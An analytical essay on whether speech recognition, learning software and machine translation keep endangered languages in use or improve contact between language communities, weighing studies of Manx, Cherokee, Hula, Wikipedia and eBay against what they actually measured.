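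He also claims that conservation has "negligible impact on digital ascent", his term for a language's entry into everyday online use. His evidence is that the number of texts in online language archives hardly helped the program classify languages. His choice of examples partly produced that result, because his heritage languages included Latin and Sanskrit, which have a great deal of stored text. Data from 2012 and 2013 alone cannot show what an archive does for a language over decades. He is still right to distinguish between storing material in a language and using the language.

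A writing system does not guarantee use either. *Oral to Web*, the study of minority languages in Bangladesh, reports that Chak, Koda, Kol and Pangkhua have established writing systems but are still endangered. The remaining speakers of another language, Rengmitcha, are elderly and isolated, and their younger relatives know a few words at most. Good recordings of Rengmitcha will be valuable to linguists and perhaps to descendants, but parents have already stopped passing it on.

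The sociolinguist Joshua Fishman considered the home decisive. In his 1991 book *Reversing Language Shift*, he wrote, "That which is not transmitted cannot be maintained", and argued that nobody can reverse language shift across a society without first succeeding in families and local communities.

*Assessing Endangerment* (Lewis and Simons, 2010) summarises the eight-level scale that Fishman used to describe how far a language's transmission has broken down. At level 6, all generations speak the language and children learn it as their first language. At level 7, parents know it but do not pass it on, and at level 8 only grandparents speak it. Levels 5 to 1 add writing, schooling, work, local media and finally national institutions. Most language software serves these upper levels by helping people write, study and deal with officials. Fishman warned that language movements could exhaust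 themselves by working on the wrong things first.

Technology could still matter on his account. Lewis and Simons explain that languages tend to lose some of their uses before they lose speakers. As people stop speaking a language at work or in the market, parents may decide that another language will be worth more to their children. A tool that gave the language new uses might therefore change their decision.

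Romaine (2006), in *Planning for the Survival of Linguistic Diversity*, doubts that Fishman's model suits most endangered languages. The model grew out of the problems of European minorities and relies on languages keeping separate uses. When Fishman returned to a dozen cases ten years later, he found no dramatic successes. Romaine asks what it would mean for a language to survive without parents passing it on as a mother tongue.

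Manx, the Celtic language of the Isle of Man, had a few hundred speakers in the 1960s and has about 2,200 today, according to *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary* (Bartley and Ragni, 2025). Families alone could hardly have raised so many new speakers so quickly, so most of them probably learned Manx outside the home. A fair test of whether technology keeps a language in use should count people who learn it this way as well as children who learn it from their parents.

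### What a tool would have to change

Suppose an invented language has 10,000 speakers in one generation, and the population is constant, so that there is one child for each speaker. If 60 per cent of the children learn the language, the next generation has 6,000 speakers, the one after that 3,600, and the third 2,160. In general:

speakers in the next generation = (speakers now × children per speaker × share of children who learn) + people who learn later

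Software is unlikely to change how many children people have, but it might change the share of children who learn the language at home or the number of people who learn it later. The table shows what happens to the invented language if a tool raises one of these.

| Change | After one generation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 3,600 | 2,160 |
| 70 per cent of children learn at home | 7,000 | 4,900 | 3,430 |
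| 1,000 people per generation learn later, and 60 per cent of their children learn from them | 7,000 | 5,200 | 4,120 |
| 1,000 people per generation learn later, and none of their children learn from them | 7,000 | 4,600 | 3,160 |

All three improvements have the same effect after one generation. By the third generation, the language has almost 1,000 more speakers if later learners raise their children in it than if they do not. So it matters whether learners become fluent and keen enough to speak the language to their children from birth.

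The changes are also large. To move from 60 to 70 per cent, a quarter of the families who do not now pass on the language would have to start doing so. Teaching 1,000 people per generation means about 40 new speakers a year, if a generation lasts 25 years. Keeping the total at 10,000 through later learning alone would take 160 new speakers a year, even if the learners passed the language on as often as everyone else.

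Real communities are more complicated than this calculation, because people migrate, marry speakers of other languages, or only half know a language. But the calculation shows why a better archive can raise the number of speakers only if someone learns the language from it or decides because of it to speak the language to a child.

### Transcribing recordings

Speech recognition could transcribe a community's old recordings for teachers and learners. If some of those learners became speakers, the language would gain users.

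Bartley and Ragni worked on the first step of this route for Manx and for Cornish, Cornwall's Celtic language, which has about 600 speakers. Training a speech recogniser normally uses sentence-length clips with exact transcripts, which these communities did not have. They had spoken dictionaries, in which people pronounce single words, and long recordings with some accompanying text. Bartley and Ragni trained a rough recogniser on the dictionary clips. They used it to match the long recordings to their texts and cut the recordings into sentences, then trained better recognisers on the result.

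They measured word error rate, which works like character error rate but counts words instead of letters. With 40 minutes of Manx dictionary clips, the rate fell below 50 per cent for carefully pronounced speech. With all the clips and some sentences of the right kind, their best systems reached about 15 per cent for careful speech and 31 per cent for conversation.

The Cornish results show that one good score can be misleading. The system's error rate was 7.7 per cent on audiobook-style readings but 72.6 per cent on a five-minute interview. All 39 hours of its sentence-length training data came from a single reader. Bartley and Ragni point out that even a transcript that poor can help people search recordings for particular words. That would be useful in an archive, but a beginner could not learn to follow a conversation from such a transcript.

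Bartley and Ragni did not test whether learners used the transcripts or learned more from them. They describe speech recognition as "central" to revival efforts, but the paper they cite for this is about building a speech collection and recogniser for folklore in Ainu, an Indigenous language of Japan. Manx was already recovering before they built their recogniser. As the number of speakers grew, the community published more than 300 hours of teaching material, podcasts and interviews, and Bartley and Ragni could build the recogniser because people had already made recordings like these.

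Taguchi, Takubo and Chiang (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages*, studied how speech recognition affects the people who transcribe Ikema, a language of Okinawa in Japan with about 1,300 speakers, most of them over 60. They found that it substantially reduced the time and mental effort of transcription, which helps when few people can do the work and they are growing old. Speech recognition could help preserve a record of Ikema, but children would still have to start learning the language for it to stay in use.

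### Teaching learners

Where parents no longer speak a language to their children, teaching is the most direct way to get new speakers. *How can NLP Help Revitalize Endangered Languages?* (Zhang, Frey and Bansal, 2022) sets out a plan for Cherokee. Frey, a citizen of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, learned Cherokee as a second language and had taught it for more than ten years. Cherokee was widely used until about the 1930s. United States boarding schools punished children for speaking it, and later the banks, shops and factories in Cherokee communities operated in English. By around the 1950s, a generation had grown up with only English at home.

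Zhang and colleagues proposed software that would make multiple-choice quizzes by removing words from existing Cherokee texts and adding plausible wrong answers. It could also mark simple exercises and estimate how hard a text is, so that learners get suitable reading. They also wanted an online community where learners and speakers would share material and correct each other. Their reasons were that Cherokee has few teachers and that writing exercises by hand is slow.

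This kind of practice could help with some difficult parts of the language. Cherokee uses a different verb for "I have" depending on the kind of thing: *agiha* for something solid, *agineha* for a liquid, *agina'a* for something flexible and *agikaha* for a living thing. A program can drill these forms reliably if a speaker has checked the examples.

The paper tested components that might support such software, but did not test them with learners. Speech recognition got about 21 per cent of words wrong when it wrote in the Cherokee syllabary, the language's own script. A program for reading printed pages got 36 per cent of words wrong on full pages and 15 per cent once someone had cut away the pictures and background. The team's translation system was "far from being practically useful", since it translated fragments of a sentence but made major mistakes with the rest.

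Researchers have continued to work on Cherokee translation. *Transcending Language Boundaries* (2024) describes a Cherokee translation task for language models. In *NushuRescue* (2024), a method using OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo translated with 28 per cent accuracy when given 35 sample sentences and 42 per cent when given 300. Current models are much stronger in general and may do better. Accurate translation would help learners check their work and fluent speakers draft documents. But someone would have to test what learners can say without it to find out whether it produces more speakers.

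Learners would need to speak a language well before they could pass it on to their children. Kornai quotes the linguist William Poser, who said in 2012 that he had never met a child who could hold even a simple conversation as a result of British Columbia's native-language classes. Poser thought that only true immersion offered any hope of revival, and that even much better classes would not produce adults fluent enough to raise children in these languages. This is one person's judgement, and some programmes may have improved since. But knowing some of a language is different from being able to raise a family in it, and quiz scores would not show that difference.

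### Making the language usable for daily tasks

Software might also keep a language in use by letting people do things in it that they now do in another language. They could dictate messages, read the news or ask about a crop disease. This route fits best with Fishman's account of how languages lose uses.

People may not use a language online even when they have the opportunity, as Norway shows. Norwegian has two official written forms, Bokmål and Nynorsk, and public bodies publish in both. Kornai cites an estimate that seven people used Bokmål for each one who used Nynorsk. But when he searched Norwegian websites, he found 1.62 billion words of Bokmål and 26 million of Nynorsk, a ratio of about 62 to one. He calculated that Nynorsk made up well under 1 per cent of what people wrote for themselves. Official support, good internet access and a large Wikipedia had not been enough to make people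 write much in Nynorsk. The result covers only writing, so it is little guide to how Norwegians speak at home.

A language can also remain in everyday use with almost no presence online. When Kornai wrote, Mandinka had 1.35 million speakers and official status in Senegal and the Gambia, and speakers of all ages thought well of it. Fewer than 1 per cent could read and write it, and its trial Wikipedia had attracted no native speakers. Kornai expected Mandinka to fail online. It is an open question whether that will eventually weaken the language in the home, and his data are not enough to answer it.

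The Hula community in Papua New Guinea, whose language has about 10,000 speakers, has begun work on tools for daily life through its platform, *Vavanagi*. The project began in a WhatsApp group, where members wondered whether AI could speed up Bible translation. Volunteers translate short English sentences into Hula, and reviewers check the translations. By early 2026, 77 translators had produced 12,124 sentence pairs, and reviewers had approved 91 per cent of the sentences at the first attempt. The technology for the whole platform had cost less than $20. Members in the cities, who often speak Hula less, contribute to a prize fund that pays village translators 0.10 kina per sentence.

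The community plans to use this data to train translation and speech recognition systems, and then to build an app for use in markets and with the media. So far the project has measured the amount of text and how easy eight translators found the platform to use. Their ratings averaged 73.4 out of 100, which is above average for software. They were lukewarm about using it frequently, as one might expect of a platform for a single task.

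The reviewers also noticed that teenagers in the village often speak Tok Pisin, one of Papua New Guinea's national languages, to each other, although they understand their parents' Hula. An app that translates between Hula and English could help a Hula speaker at a market stall, but it would not obviously give two teenagers a reason to switch from Tok Pisin to Hula. To find out, the community would have to compare what teenagers speak before and after the app arrives.

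The translation work is already a small new use for Hula. Translators have written an average of about 157 sentences each, and people in the village have earned money for knowing the language well. This use may end if the work stops once the collection is large enough.

### Raising the language's standing

Children may avoid a language because they think it is old-fashioned or useless. Seeing it in a game, on a phone or in a robot might change their minds. Kornai treats loss of prestige among the young as one of the early signs that a language is dying, so using technology to improve children's view of a language deserves serious attention, even though the results are hard to measure.

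Danielle Boyer, a member of the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians in Michigan, invented a toy robot to help keep Indigenous languages in use. NPR's *Meet the robots programmed by kids to speak their Indigenous languages* (2026) describes her SkoBots, which sit on a child's shoulder and speak Anishinaabemowin, a group of languages that includes Ojibwe, Odawa and Potawatomi. A child can ask how to say "bear" and hear *makwa*. Boyer said many young people who study their languages at school see them as "another homework assignment". She has taught hundreds of Native American children to build their own robots.

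A SkoBot uses a form of AI to recognise a trigger word, then plays a recording. It does not generate speech or text, so it cannot invent a word. Boyer has seen ChatGPT invent words in Anishinaabemowin and considers this dangerous for learners. Even if the robots prove very effective, we would therefore learn little from them about the benefits of adding Anishinaabemowin to a language model. Their success might suggest that much of the teaching can be done with a few checked recordings and an enthusiastic teacher.

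NPR reports how many children have taken part, but cites no test of what they learned or whether they spoke more Anishinaabemowin afterwards. The closest it comes to evidence from a home is an account of Holden Hoy, a 12-year-old who recorded his robot's answers in his own voice. His mother said that he had been teaching her new things. One enthusiastic family does not show what happened in the others, but it suggests measuring whether children who bring words home encourage their parents to start learning, which would reverse the usual direction of transmission.

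*Vavanagi* also claims that its voice features and shared work increase the prestige of Hula and connect generations. Many community members expressed a strong wish to reconnect with their heritage. But the project did not measure attitudes to Hula before people used the platform, so the claim is a hope based on what organisers have seen. Researchers could test it by playing teenagers recordings of the same person speaking Hula and Tok Pisin, asking them to rate the speaker in each recording, and repeating this after a year.

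### What researchers offer as evidence

These projects are typical in promising more than they measure. In *Beyond Good Intentions*, Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla (2026) examined 100 papers on multilingual technology and low-resource languages and judged that 42 per cent relied on weak support for their claims. Some offered anecdotes or unsupported warnings, some cited their authors' own work or a few familiar papers from the same field, and others promised to reduce inequality without explaining how the technical work would do so.

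Only about seven of the papers (7 per cent) were about reviving languages. Ousidhoum and colleagues found that these often neither explained clearly how the technology would help nor gave evidence from people using it. Across the whole sample, 76 papers supported their claims with earlier research on language technology, while nine cited scientific articles from other fields, news reports or opinion polls. The Ainu citation in the paper on Manx and Cornish is another example of relying on language technology research. A computer scientist who wants to know why children stop speaking a language would probably learn more from linguists and sociologists.

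For their survey, Ousidhoum and colleagues chose well-known papers, followed citations from them and searched for words such as "revival" and "decolonization", so the 42 per cent figure does not describe the whole field. They read mainly abstracts and introductions, where researchers are most likely to make large claims and least likely to qualify them. They did not ask the papers' authors for their views. Two of the three researchers did all the labelling, and although they agreed more than 90 per cent of the time, other readers might have chosen different labels.

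The survey's figures also need some care. It recorded an "explicit pathway to impact" in 85 per cent of the papers. This is compatible with the 42 per cent, because the label requires only that a paper connect a particular piece of technology with a particular goal, not that it show the connection works. Still, the overlap makes the 42 per cent depend heavily on judgement. The survey shows that many researchers have not made their case, but their tools may still help.

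People who work with Indigenous languages are often optimistic about technology. *Indigenous Language Revitalization, Promotion, and Education* (Galla, 2016) reports a 2009 survey of 80 people connected with at least 47 Indigenous languages, who mostly described technology as helpful for learning and teaching. For *The Imagination and Practice of Applying AI Technology*, Suqluman (2026) interviewed teachers, cultural workers, young learners and developers about using AI for Truku, an Indigenous language of Taiwan. They thought AI could help produce lessons and make young people more willing to engage with the language, though most said it could not save Truku on its own.

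Such opinions deserve weight, because a teacher may notice a change in a class long before a researcher measures it. But they cannot show how much the technology contributed, because a class with a new app often has a new teacher or new funding too, and people who answer a survey about technology may like it more than their neighbours do. *It's how you do things that matters* (2024) asked researchers who work with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities what role technology plays in sustaining language use. It starts from the observation that many Australian languages are endangered because of colonial oppression, not a lack of data or software.

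None of these projects reports following speakers or learners for long enough to see whether they used the language more. A search of computer-science preprints from 2024 onwards found no study that did so for any language, but it did not cover linguistics or education journals, which may contain one.

### Chang's propositions about Hakka

Studies based on national surveys from 2004, 2011 and 2016 connect the decline of Hakka, a minority Chinese language of Taiwan, with television, migration out of Hakka districts and marriage between Hakka and other people. In *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, Chang (2026) asks whether AI could be another cause if people find it easier to get things done in Mandarin or English, a question researchers could test.

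The paper sets out eight propositions, three of which bear directly on how much people use the language:

- If a language or one of its varieties has a smaller share of the data, AI will perform tasks in it less well (proposition 1).
- If people are able and willing to use the minority language, worse AI performance will make them switch to a dominant language more often (proposition 2).
- If developers build in the language's varieties, local knowledge, useful services and community control, people will have more access to the language, complete more tasks in it and produce more new material (proposition 7).

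The other five propositions concern whether AI makes a language more uniform and whether community control helps prevent this. One of them, proposition 4, describes a possible cycle in which people write less Hakka, developers train new models on more machine-written Hakka, and later collections contain a narrower range of Hakka.

Proposition 2 is the easiest to test, and it bears on the claim by supporters of wide coverage that missing software speeds up language shift. A researcher could give fluent Hakka speakers the same tasks with either a good assistant or a deliberately poor one, chosen at random, and count how often they switched away from Hakka. Bilingual people change languages for many reasons, so Chang would count only the switching that the tool's failures cause. A researcher could finish the experiment in weeks. It would show whether poor software changes the language people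 use with software, but not whether they then speak less Hakka to their children.

Proposition 7 would be harder to disprove. Chang says that users' abilities and institutional conditions may limit the effect, so a supporter could explain almost any failure by blaming the school system or the users' weak Hakka. To test it, researchers would need to name the conditions in advance and predict where the technology should work. Chang presents no measurements and says that some of the mechanisms may prove weak. Chang also insists on following people over time, since they may try a new tool because it is new and then drop it.

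### A study that could settle the matter

The most informative study would compare similar communities before and after some of them get a tool. Suppose forty villages or neighbourhoods share a language that some parents still pass on, and want a speech or learning app in it. Researchers could draw lots to decide which twenty get the app first. The others would get the same money and staff time for activities without the app, such as storytelling or classes with elders, and could have the app later. Without this second group, researchers couldn't tell whether a gain came from the app or from the money and attention that came with it.

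Before the app is introduced, researchers would record which languages parents speak to children, which languages children speak to each other, and how well the children understand and speak the community's language. Surveys alone would be unreliable, because parents who are proud of a language may overstate how much they use it. Families could also agree to carry a recorder for a few randomly chosen hours. They could delete anything they wanted, and the community would keep the recordings. The researchers would repeat these measurements every year for at least five years. They would also track how many people still use the app, because an app that everyone abandons after a month fails for a different reason than one that people enjoy but that doesn't change how they speak.

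A simple comparison would need about 350 children in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 70 per cent in the share who learn the language, at the usual level of statistical significance. Children in the same village influence each other, so the real figure could easily be double that. Hula might have enough children for such a study, but Ikema, with 1,300 mostly elderly speakers, would not. For languages as small as Ikema, researchers would have to combine results from several languages or follow a few families closely.

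The study should also include adults and teenagers who learn outside the home, since a language like Manx can gain speakers that way. For these learners, it should mainly measure whether they speak the language with other people after the course or app ends, and eventually whether they speak it to their own children. Five years would be enough to see whether parents had changed which language they speak at home. But a child who is four when the study begins may not become a parent for another 25 years, so somebody would have to keep the records and contact the participants again.

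## Does machine translation bring communities together?

Machine translation may do more for contact between communities than for the survival of a language. Two people who share no language need an interpreter to deal with each other, unless one of them spends years learning the other's language. Many exchanges are not worth that time or money. If machine translation is almost free, people would probably trade, read and talk across languages more often. The increase depends on how many exchanges were prevented only by the language barrier, because people also need a reason to make contact.

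### A better translator on eBay

Some of the clearest evidence comes from 2014, long before today's language models, when eBay replaced Microsoft's Bing Translator with its own system for shoppers in Spanish-speaking Latin America. The new system translated shoppers' Spanish searches into English, found matching items and showed their titles in Spanish. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2018) compares the growth in American sellers' exports to these countries with the growth in their exports to countries that did not get the system, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if exports to Latin America grew by 20 per cent and exports to the comparison countries by 5 per cent, the estimated effect of the new system would be 15 percentage points.

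The working paper estimated that exports rose by 17.5 to 20.9 per cent, but the version published in 2019 lowered this to 10.9 per cent. In MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, Brynjolfsson compared that effect to making the world 26 per cent smaller. The effect is large given the modest improvement in translation, with experts accepting 90 per cent of the new system's Spanish titles, compared with 82 per cent of Bing's. In the working paper, the gains were larger for cheap products, products with long titles and inexperienced buyers, as one would expect if language had been the obstacle.

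But eBay was an easy case, because both languages are widely spoken, the shoppers were already on the site, and product titles are short. Brynjolfsson himself warned against generalising, because in many other settings people have to change much more than the software before they benefit. The main analysis also covered only sales from Americans to Latin Americans, so it doesn't show whether Latin American sellers found more customers in the United States.

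In *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills*, Frey hopes that small firms in Nairobi or Dhaka will bid for projects abroad. Machine translation seems more likely to help firms in Dhaka than in Nairobi, because many professionals in Nairobi already work in English.

### Google Translate comes to Wikipedia

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, so it is a better place to see how translation affects smaller languages. Since 2015 its editors have had a tool that shows an article beside a machine-translated draft, which they correct before publishing. In January 2019 the Wikimedia Foundation added Google's neural translation system to the tool, which had relied on weaker systems.

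Zhu and Walker (2026), in *The AI Democratization Paradox*, used this change to study 132 editions from 2017 to 2020. Seventy-eight got Google's system immediately and another 12 by August 2020. The other 42 were in languages that Google did not yet support, so they served as a comparison group. Zhu and Walker used the editions' earlier activity and the comparison group to estimate how many articles each of the 90 editions would have translated without Google, then subtracted that estimate from the actual number.

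The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. Their trends were similar before 2019, but languages that Google did not support tend to be small, so they are an imperfect match for Spanish or Arabic. Zhu and Walker therefore also compared the first 78 languages with their own activity a year earlier. They found a gain of 79 articles a month, close to the 71 in the main analysis.

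Each edition gained those 71 articles a month on average, an increase of 83 per cent on the earlier average of 85. By the last six months the gain had reached 119 a month, or 139 per cent, which is the study's headline figure. More people used the tool, and each of them translated more.

People also read the new articles. After an initial peak, a translated article settled at 80 to 90 views a month, about the same as articles translated before Google's machine translation was introduced. An original and its translation together drew about 1.6 times as many readers as the original had before, so most of the translation's readers seem to have been new. Zhu and Walker estimate 12.3 million extra page views over two years, but their formula counts only one month of views for each article. If the articles kept their readers, the total would be well over 100 million.

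### Why the largest editions gained most

The best-resourced tenth of editions gained three to four times as many articles as those in the middle, and more than ten times as many as the smallest. The table, from Zhu and Walker's online appendix, shows the extra translated articles per month for three ways of grouping the editions.

| Editions grouped by | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of active editors | 0.6 | 56.6 | 256.6 |
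| Number of existing articles | 13.3 | 78.3 | 181.3 |
| Reliance on translation before 2019 | 109.7 | 28.5 | 3.3 |

The editions that relied most on translation gained only 3.3 articles a month, too few to distinguish from no effect. One might have expected these editions, which include Lao, Punjabi and Hakka, to benefit most, because translations made up 15 to 20 per cent of their articles before 2019.

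Zhu and Walker think the smallest editions had too few editors. An editor still has to choose an article, correct the draft and publish it, and before 2019 fewer than ten people a month used the tool in the average edition. Editions for which Google's translations were better did not gain more. This supports Zhu and Walker's explanation, but only for languages that Google already supported. For a language that machines translate very badly, quality could easily be the main obstacle. Models have become much better since 2020 and can now draft articles in many more languages, though somebody who knows the language still has to check the drafts.

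They also claim that large editions gained more relative to their size than small ones. To adjust for size, they divided the number of translated articles by the natural logarithm of the number of existing articles. This hardly adjusts for size, because an edition with a million articles is 100 times as large as one with 10,000, but the logarithm of its article count is only 1.5 times as large. Small editions may have gained as much relative to their size as large ones.

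### What the quality figures leave out

Zhu and Walker report that quality did not decline as the number of translations grew. Their first measure, the share of translated articles that editors later deleted, fell after January 2019. But they calculated it for all languages combined, because the monthly figures for small editions varied too much. Large editions publish most of the translations, so the result mostly reflects those editions.

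A low deletion rate in a small Wikipedia edition could mean that nobody is checking the articles. Editors of French Wikipedia will probably notice a bad article and remove it, but where only two or three people are active, it may stay up for years. Some small Wikipedias have filled with errors this way.

The other measure, an automatic score based on an article's length, references, sections and images, rose on average from 0.444 to 0.466. The score works in any language because it does not assess the writing itself, so an ungrammatical article with plenty of references could score well. Both measures compare articles before and after the change but lack the comparison group that makes the main result convincing. They provide some reassurance about large editions but very little evidence about small ones, where fluent readers would have to judge a sample of articles.

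### Which way knowledge travels

Most of the new articles came from English. English Wikipedia was the source of 68 per cent of translations before Google's system arrived and 81 per cent afterwards. If editors had translated 100 articles before the change and 183 afterwards, in line with the average gain, the number from English would have risen from 68 to 148, and the number from all other languages combined only from 32 to 35.

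Almost no articles were translated into English, because English Wikipedia's rules restrict translated articles. Zhu and Walker therefore excluded English as a target language, so they could not measure whether better translation helped English speakers learn from speakers of other languages.

English Wikipedia already covers much of what interests readers of other large languages. Over 60 per cent of the most-read Spanish and Portuguese articles in 2024 also existed in English, while most of the other large editions had only about 5 to 13 per cent of the most-read English articles. There was therefore much more to translate from English than into it, at least among the ten largest editions, the only ones compared. These figures exclude knowledge that speakers of small languages have never put on Wikipedia.

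Translating English articles into other languages is still valuable. Bengali Wikipedia had about 80,000 articles in 2019 for almost 300 million speakers, so translations can give Bengali speakers important information they couldn't read before, such as about a disease or a legal right. The study also found that translations reached a wider spread of languages than before, although the largest editions gained the most. But translating English articles into Bengali doesn't teach English speakers about Bengal.

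Translated articles might also replace ones that local people would have written. Zhu and Walker found no statistically significant fall in articles written without the tool and conclude that translation did not displace them. But one of their estimates is a fall of about 26 per cent, with a margin of error running from a fall of nearly half to a small rise, so the study cannot rule out either substantial displacement or none.

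Editors' choices mattered too. After the change, 37 per cent of translated biographies were about women, about twice the share in English Wikipedia. Zhu and Walker take this as a sign that editors used the technology to correct an imbalance. But the averages in their appendix imply that the share was already about 38 per cent before Google's system arrived, so the software seems to have helped editors do more of what they were already doing. Articles about places in sub-Saharan Africa rose by only 0.4 per edition per month, compared with 8.6 for Central and Eastern Europe and Central Asia. This was a large proportional increase from the earlier African figure of 0.2, but still very few articles.

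Little is translated from small languages into English, even though models translate better in that direction than in the other. Accuracy therefore cannot be the reason. For a small community's writing to reach outsiders, its members have to publish something they want outsiders to read, and outsiders have to be interested.

### Going through English

Two small communities may want to communicate with each other rather than with English speakers. A set of 1,600 languages has about 2.6 million combinations of source and target language. A developer who translates through English needs only 3,198 of them, one into English and one out of it for each of the other 1,599 languages. A single multilingual model can attempt all the combinations directly, but much of the available parallel text has English on one side.

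Each extra translation step can add errors. If a system keeps the meaning of 80 per cent of sentences at each step, and the mistakes are independent, only 64 per cent are still correct after two steps. Some distinctions are lost even when both translations are correct. Quechua and Guarani, two Indigenous languages of South America, each have one word for "we" that includes the listener and another that does not. English uses the same word for both. When a Quechua speaker says "we are going to eat", the English translation does not show whether the Guarani speaker is invited, so the system may choose the wrong Guarani word. Translating through Spanish would cause the same problem, because Spanish does not make this distinction either.

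Direct translation can preserve such details if the model has learned them. In the human evaluation of Meta's Omnilingual MT, raters scored translations between low-resource languages almost as highly as translations from better-resourced languages into low-resource ones. This result is encouraging, but it covers only eight combinations, and the scores do not show whether translating through English would have been better or worse.

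Neighbouring communities often share a language, such as Swahili in East Africa or Tok Pisin in Papua New Guinea, so they may have little use for machine translation at the market. Translating directly between their own languages would help more where people speak the shared language badly, or where communities live far apart but have a common interest. For example, Quechua and Guarani teachers might want to exchange lessons.

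### Strangers in the same conversation

Social media companies now translate posts automatically. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026), a set of design proposals, argues that most people ignore a "translate" button, so automatic translation should lead them to read more posts written in other languages.

X began automatic translation for Japanese users in late March 2026. According to Unseen Japan, its head of product called the launch "the largest cultural exchange event in history", while some people in Japan wondered whether it was causing more friction than harmony. Asia Business Daily's *Rebuilding the Tower of Babel* reports that cultural and political discussions expanded, but some users found the feature annoying. One compared it to waking up to find foreigners going through the fridge. People who wrote for readers at home now had an audience that did not share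 their context, and even an accurately translated joke or insult can cause a quarrel.

Meta's Threads is testing automatic translation of Chinese, Japanese and Korean posts into English for American users (Hutchinson, 2026, *Threads tests automatic post translations*). These languages all have a great deal of text and many millions of speakers, so the test is little guide to what would happen with Hausa or Quechua.

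Gaps in machine translation can also bring people into contact. In early 2025, many American TikTok users moved to RedNote, a Chinese platform also known as Xiaohongshu, which soon added its own translation feature. Feng, Chen and Lan (2026), in *Tower of Babel in Cross-Cultural Communication*, analysed over 70,000 comments in which newcomers asked for Chinese names and Chinese users replied. They chose these exchanges because they considered the task beyond machine translation. A good name depends on its sound, meaning and associations, and perhaps on what the person is like. A current language model could probably suggest a decent one, but a newcomer who used it would have had no reason to ask a stranger.

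Live conversation is harder to translate than a post, because a mistake can disrupt what follows. *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (2025) describes online meetings in which participants used live translation. Some reported serious trouble when the system mistranslated remarks about the conversation itself, such as a question about who should speak first. The other person could then think the speaker had raised a new topic. Sometimes the system translated into the wrong language even though participants had selected the correct one.

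*Spatial Audio Rendering for Real-Time Speech Translation in Virtual Meetings* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people understood translated speech better without video than with it. On a translated video call, watching someone's lips move to different words can feel like watching a dubbed film. Live translation has been improving quickly, and better models should reduce wording errors. Some delays will remain, because in some languages the verb comes at the end of the sentence and a translator has to wait for it.

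### Will people still learn each other's languages?

If machines translate well, fewer people may learn a language for work. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as an app. Where interest in Google Translate was higher, translator employment did worse, and employers' demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German weakened. Frey estimates the loss at about 28,000 translator jobs that would otherwise have appeared between 2010 and 2023.

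The researchers used several checks to rule out other causes, but local interest in Google Translate only indirectly measures how much employers rely on it. Job adverts also show what employers want, not how many people study a language. The five languages are all large, and few people learn a small language because a job advert requires it.

Machine translation could help or harm a small language, depending on who relies on it instead of learning another language. If Wolof speakers could study and deal with officials through a machine, they would need French less, and parents might feel less pressure to raise their children in it. This would help people keep Wolof. But if nurses and teachers who move to a Wolof-speaking town could rely on a machine, they would have less need to learn Wolof, and the language would lose potential learners.

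Good translation from small languages may well come before good translation into them, because models process text in small languages better than they generate it. Better machine translation could reduce paid work in interpreting, one of the few jobs in which people earn money from knowing a small language.

Machine translation should have much less effect on people who learn a language for its own sake. Almost every Manx speaker also speaks English, so learners do not need Manx to talk to them. They learn it because of family, identity or a love of the language, and a translation app does not change those reasons. The risk is greater for languages that newcomers now learn because they have no other way to talk to their neighbours.

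No study described here measured whether translation made people more or less likely to learn a small language or pass it on. Researchers could begin by giving a good translation app to half the newcomers to a town and comparing how much of the local language the two groups speak two years later. The app might even help newcomers learn the language if it gets them through the first awkward conversations.

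### Evidence of better contact

A rise in translated pages shows only that more text is available. To show that contact between two communities has improved, researchers would have to study how people in both communities use translation. They could track how many readers each community's writing attracts in the other, who starts conversations, how often the other side replies, and whether the same people talk again a month later. If nearly all the reading goes one way, translation has usefully widened one community's access to the other's writing but has not created an exchange between them.

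Researchers would also need to know whether people understood each other. *Ouvia* (2026) offers a starting point. A person writes a message of 40 to 60 words with important details such as names and quantities, a system translates it, and a bilingual checker verifies the translation. The sender, who does not know the other language, says how far to trust the translation. A researcher could also ask what the recipient now intends to do and compare the answer with what the sender wanted. For example, if a trader asks for six sacks on Friday, the researcher could check whether six sacks arrive that day.

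More contact may also make people like each other less, as the complaints about X suggest. Researchers could ask members of both communities what they believe about each other before translation becomes available and again a year later, to check whether those beliefs have become more accurate as well as friendlier.

Social media companies are in the best position to run such a study, because they can turn translation on for some randomly chosen users and not for others. Threads could do this in its current test and compare how often the two groups reply to Japanese or Korean posts, how many of those conversations continue, and how many end in a block or a report of abuse. The test translates only into English, so a fair trial would also have to translate Americans' posts into Japanese and Korean.

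## Errors, weak safeguards and surveillance of speakers

Translation errors can do more harm in medicine than on social media, since a mistranslated dose can injure someone. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that hospitals often use commercial translation systems, even for conversations between doctors and patients, and that some emergency managers in the United States use them too. Accurate software can also harm the people whose language it handles. A chatbot's safeguards may work less well in their language than in English, and a government may use the software to monitor what they write.

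### Translating health advice in a crisis

In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested four open-weight models on COVID-19 information in 30 languages. The sentences came from TICO-19, which human translators produced in 2020, mostly for languages of Africa and Asia. The researchers scored the translations with spBLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and works much like ChrF++ but compares words and parts of words. They treat a score below 20 as a sign of substantial information loss and one above 35 as generally understandable.

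Three of the four models did worse translating out of English than into it. Meta's No Language Left Behind model averaged 32 out of English and 41 into it, and Aya-101, a multilingual model from the company Cohere, averaged 22 and 33. The exception was X-ALMA, a translation model that did badly in both directions. The direction matters in an emergency because aid workers use translation into English to understand people and translation out of English to tell them what to do.

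The fourth model was the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.2, which officially supports only eight languages. When translating from English, it scored 38 for Brazilian Portuguese, one of the eight, but 0.5 for Amharic and 0.03 for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. It still scored 27 for Indonesian, which it also does not officially support.

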